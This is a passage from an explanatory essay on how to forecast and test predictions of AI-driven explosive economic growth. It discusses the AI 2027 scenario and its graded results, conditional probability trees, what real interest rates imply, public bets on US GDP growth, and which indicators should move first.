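The prediction that people could no longer live on wages has better support. Hanson derives it from supply and demand in competitive markets. But firms under pressure to cut costs would replace expensive workers even in markets that were far from perfect, and a state that had stopped protecting human property would have no reason to protect human wages. These arguments all assume that machines can do nearly all the work for less than people need to live on, so they aren't evidence that AGI is coming, though they are good evidence about what would follow if it did.

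Disagreement can be more informative. Hanson expects the human share of wealth to fall even if property is secure, while in Trammell and Patel's world people go on owning everything. They use much the same economics, but Hanson's ems can own things, unlike Trammell and Patel's machines. In the example with 30 per cent returns, that legal difference alone determines whether the human share after 60 years is 100 per cent or 6 per cent.

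## Putting probabilities on scenarios and checking them

Many predictions of very fast growth are too vague to be proved wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, as Moll and Imas report. Neither statement comes with a probability, so ten more years of 2 per cent growth would not refute either.

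A forecast that others can score needs an event, a date, a way to measure the event and a probability. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

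### What detail adds to a scenario

Some forecasters begin with a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. During 2027, its systems advance from automating all coding to being superintelligent. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the story on past trends, comments from experts, experience at OpenAI and wargames, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments.

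The overall timeline of *AI 2027* was close to what Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, considered the median outcome when the team started writing. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), his co-author Eli Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific story is useful even if it's unlikely. The detail makes the scenario much easier to check. Anyone can compare a forecast of $18 billion in revenue with a company's accounts, while "AI companies will do well" would fit almost any result.

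Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less probable. Suppose the outline has a 20 per cent chance of coming true, and the author adds five details, each 70 per cent likely if everything before it is right. The full scenario then has a chance of 0.2 × 0.7⁵, or about 3 per cent. Readers often judge the detailed version more likely than the outline because details make it easier to imagine, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

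A wrong detail is only weak evidence against a scenario's overall outline. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* nevertheless treats the forecast as a remarkable success, though the blog's owner, Scott Alexander, is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on AI 2027.

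### Reality at 65 per cent speed

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
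| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The scenario was published in April 2025, and its main events, from automated coding to superintelligence, take place about 21 to 33 months later. At 65 per cent of that speed, they would take place 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project puts them even later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before.

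The 65 per cent depends on how one combines the results. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 per cent, with a median of 84, but seven of them concern computing power, so the AI Futures Project prefers to average by category. The choice of baseline also matters. METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of coding task that AI completes four times out of five, grew at 1.04 times the pace in the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the project published at the time, which contained an error.

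The weakest result was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The starting point was too high, mainly because the group now thinks AI helped less in early 2025 than it had assumed. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, and one of the graders later said in a reply on Second Thoughts that it had moved further ahead. So far, these results are some evidence against an early intelligence explosion, but not against large economic effects.

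The group graded its own work, which matters most for the predictions made in words. One reader pointed out that the scenario described companies updating their models "frequently" without specifying how often. Critics also make vague predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving", but two people could easily disagree about whether that came true.

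The forecasters no longer expect the original dates. At the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's median was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a scenario with a conditional tree, dividing the scenario into steps and estimating how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. Suppose explosive growth by a certain date requires three things: AI automates AI research, robots learn to do nearly all physical work, and firms build enough robots to transform production. If each has a 50 per cent chance and the three are independent, the chance of all three is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent.

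But AI that could do research would help engineers design robots, and good robots would give firms a strong reason to build more. If each later step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. Robots can still have a 50 per cent chance overall if their chance is 80 per cent when AI automates research and 20 per cent when it doesn't.

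| Treatment of the steps | Research | Robots | Production | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if they were independent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Each given the earlier ones | 50% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Later steps ignored | 50% | – | – | 50% |

Sceptics are more likely to make the mistake in the first row, and people who work on AI are more likely to make the one in the last row. They assume that if AI automates research, explosive economic growth will follow. Davidson's lower bound of 10 per cent avoids both mistakes because its second factor is the probability of explosive growth if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

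A tree can also leave out other routes to the same result. In Binder's calculations, for example, a robot economy grows very fast without any new research. If explosive growth had a 10 per cent chance even when AI didn't automate research, its total probability would rise from 32 to 37 per cent.

A careful forecaster makes the probability of each later step depend on when the earlier steps happen, as well as on whether they do. An 80 per cent chance that robots follow automated research may be reasonable over 20 years but far too high over two. If the forecast's deadline is 2033 and AI automates research in 2032, the remaining steps have almost no time to happen.

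### What the published probabilities refer to

Published forecasts often seem to disagree when they are about different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 352 AI researchers, published 2018 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2061 |
| 738 AI researchers, 2022 | The same | Median about 2059 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, early 2026 | AI fully automates coding | Medians of 2029 and the early 2030s |
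| Besiroglu, in Asterisk | Growth becomes explosive if AI automates the vast majority of tasks | 65% |
| Clancy, in Asterisk | The same | 10 to 20% |

Kokotajlo's forecast of 2029 for automating coding and the researchers' forecast of 2061 for automating everything could both be right, because coding is a small part of the total. The researchers' answers are also several years old, and the second survey closed before most of the progress covered by the AI Futures Project's comparison.

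Besiroglu and Clancy both assume that the automation has happened, so their estimates do conflict, and better forecasts of AI capabilities would do little to resolve the disagreement. Clancy also puts most of his 10 to 20 per cent near the bottom of the explosive range. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds of automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. Dividing that by Besiroglu's 65 per cent implies roughly a 77 per cent chance of automation. Someone who accepted that 77 per cent but used Clancy's figure for the next step would put the overall chance at 8 to 15 per cent.

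Expertise affects the answers too. In another survey, the median date for human-level machine intelligence was before 2050 among AI researchers and after 2070 among economists, though the results changed with the wording of the question. Karger and colleagues found a similar gap in growth forecasts.

Neither optimists nor sceptics about AI have clearly been more accurate recently. Participants in a survey on AI progress in 2025 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached only 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts. However, someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect scores to rise quickly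 and still think human-level AI is far away. A good record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore only weak evidence of skill at predicting growth.

Few of these forecasters lose money if they are wrong. The economist Basil Halperin points out in an interview with Benzell and Fradkin (*Basil Halperin*) that Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, is not a prediction market, because users have no financial reason to keep their forecasts up to date. He knew of no long-term market on when advanced AI will arrive. The closest was one on whether AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030.

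### What interest rates can show

Halperin's alternative is to look at markets in which investors already bet on the distant future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. In the simplest model,

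r = ρ + g / σ,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ is people's impatience and σ is their willingness to let consumption vary from year to year. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1, which economists call log utility. Expected growth of 2.5 per cent then gives a real rate of 3.5 per cent, growth of 10 per cent gives 11 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent.

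The fear of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people who don't expect to live long have less reason to save. Share prices are harder to interpret, because fast growth might raise them while extinction risk would lower them.

Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the 30-year American real interest rate was 2.75 per cent on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but well within the historical range. In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low rates that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

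A third possibility is that investors give explosive growth a moderate chance. Suppose consumption will grow by 2 per cent a year for 30 years, except that growth might jump to 30 per cent a year after the first ten years. With the same impatience and log utility, the interest rate on a 30-year bond would be as follows.

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
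| 10% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 21% |

A 20 per cent chance of explosive growth adds less than one percentage point to the interest rate. The price of a bond depends mostly on the future without explosive growth, because savers would be poorer then and need the money more. A rate of 2.75 per cent is strong evidence that investors don't regard explosive growth within 20 years as nearly certain. But we can hardly use it to distinguish a 10 per cent chance from none, because nobody knows people's impatience to within half a percentage point. Halperin also said that even expected growth of 5 per cent would be hard to detect in interest rates.

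The link between growth and interest rates has some support in ordinary times. Chow and colleagues found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds went with faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. However, these periods overlap, and none included growth near 10 per cent.

The direction of the effect is also in dispute. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI raised expected growth. The fall was clearest for releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner.

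In the standard model, such a fall means that investors expected slightly slower growth in consumption or thought an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which of several other explanations is right. For example, AI might enrich people who own shares while making people who buy safe bonds expect lower incomes. In a model with differences of this kind by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In his earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), people compete for wealth before the AI arrives, and interest rates rise.

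Chow and colleagues also acknowledge that interest rates need not rise if AI keeps creating new things worth buying, because people may then want money in the future as much as they do now, however rich they become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects more broadly that economic growth "is not really one thing".

Rates could also rise for reasons unrelated to future growth. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that investment in data centres is already putting upward pressure on rates, although a fall in housing investment offsets this for now. Data-centre investment may be a better guide than interest rates to what investors expect. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers high expected growth from this investment, with large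 uncertainty. But the spending comes from the companies most convinced about AI, whereas bond prices reflect the views of the whole market.

### A bet on 15 per cent

In August 2026, several people put money on a precise version of the question. The terms are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Against them, Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000. (Imas is not a party.)

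The first group wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 per cent above its highest level in any quarter that ended at least a year earlier. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. The figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and later revisions don't change the result once the bet is settled.

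People betting on fast growth stand to win $4 for every $1 they stake, so they break even if its probability is 20 per cent. They should think the chance is higher than that, and those betting against them should think it is lower, but the terms don't show by how much, so 20 per cent isn't necessarily anyone's forecast. Money would also be worth less to people in a much richer world. If winning meant that a bettor's income had already doubled, the $4 would be worth only $2 to them under log utility, and the bet would be worth taking only at a probability above one in three. This matters less for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

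The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he would side with Moll. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), relaying a summary by the economist Arnold Kling, reports that by November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side, Robin Hanson supported Moll's, and Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. Hanson's choice is consistent with his work on growth, since someone can expect the economy to double every few weeks eventually and still doubt that it will do so by 2033.

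We will probably learn little from the result about which probability was right. Suppose someone considers 20 per cent and 2 per cent equally plausible as the probability that growth will cross the threshold. The weight they put on the 20 per cent estimate falls only from 50 to 45 per cent if growth stays below the threshold, but rises to 91 per cent if growth crosses it.

Earlier bets allow more time and include a second measure. Matthew Barnett wins his bet if, by January 2043, either real world output or world energy use exceeds 130 per cent of its previous yearly peak. Under the terms in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, he stands to win $4,000 or lose $1,000, both in shares of an index fund bought in 2023, so the payment would grow if the stock market did. The energy condition helps with the problem Trammell describes, in which the economy changes enormously but GDP doesn't show it.

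### Which signs should come first

Waiting for GDP growth to accelerate would leave little time to prepare. If the usual account of an explosion is right, other measures should move before GDP does, in roughly the order below. The readings in the first three rows come from the scenario in *AI 2027*.

| Indicator | Reading that favours very fast growth | Reading that favours ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
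| Coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | About three working weeks long by the end of 2026 | Still hours long, or long only on tidy, self-contained tasks |
| Speed of AI software research | 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 because of AI | Small gains in controlled trials |
| Leading AI company | $55 billion in yearly revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion in 2026 | Revenue levels off as customers find few new uses |
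| World's stock of robots | Doubles every year or two | Takes about six years to double, as it did recently |
| World energy use | Grows by 10% a year or more, and speeds up | Grows at about its usual pace |
| American GDP per person | Rises 15% above its earlier peak within a year | Grows by about 2% a year |

The early indicators are further from the outcome people want to predict. Completing long coding tasks shows that AI is capable, but not that it speeds up research, and faster research doesn't by itself put robots in factories. Performance on long coding tasks will also become harder to measure as AI improves. The AI Futures Project expects that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to say with much confidence whether the events in its scenario will begin in 2027.

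Moderately faster GDP growth could be either the start of an AI-driven acceleration or an ordinary investment boom. AI-related investment added 1.39 percentage points to American growth in the year to September 2026, according to a Business Today report relayed by EconoTimes. That growth came from building data centres, and it would have been the same even if the AI inside them turned out to be disappointing. The economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 per cent a year until 2031 if there is no recession, which would fit either explanation. Robot numbers and energy use would help to tell the two apart, because an industrial explosion would need far more robots and energy.

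Interest rates have no fixed place in the order, because they could rise years before anything else if investors became convinced that explosive growth was coming, or fall for the reasons Maresca gives. A 30-year real rate well above 5 per cent would be notable if neither inflation nor government borrowing could explain it, but a low rate would not rule out a moderate chance of explosive growth.

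A conditional tree shows how much each sign should change a forecast. In the earlier example, the forecaster starts by giving explosive growth a 32 per cent chance. That would rise to 64 per cent if AI automated AI research, and to 80 per cent if robots could then do nearly all physical work. But if robots were hardly better several years after AI had automated research, the forecaster should lower the 80 per cent chance given to the robotics step. The chance of explosive growth might then fall below 32 per cent, even though the first prediction had come true.
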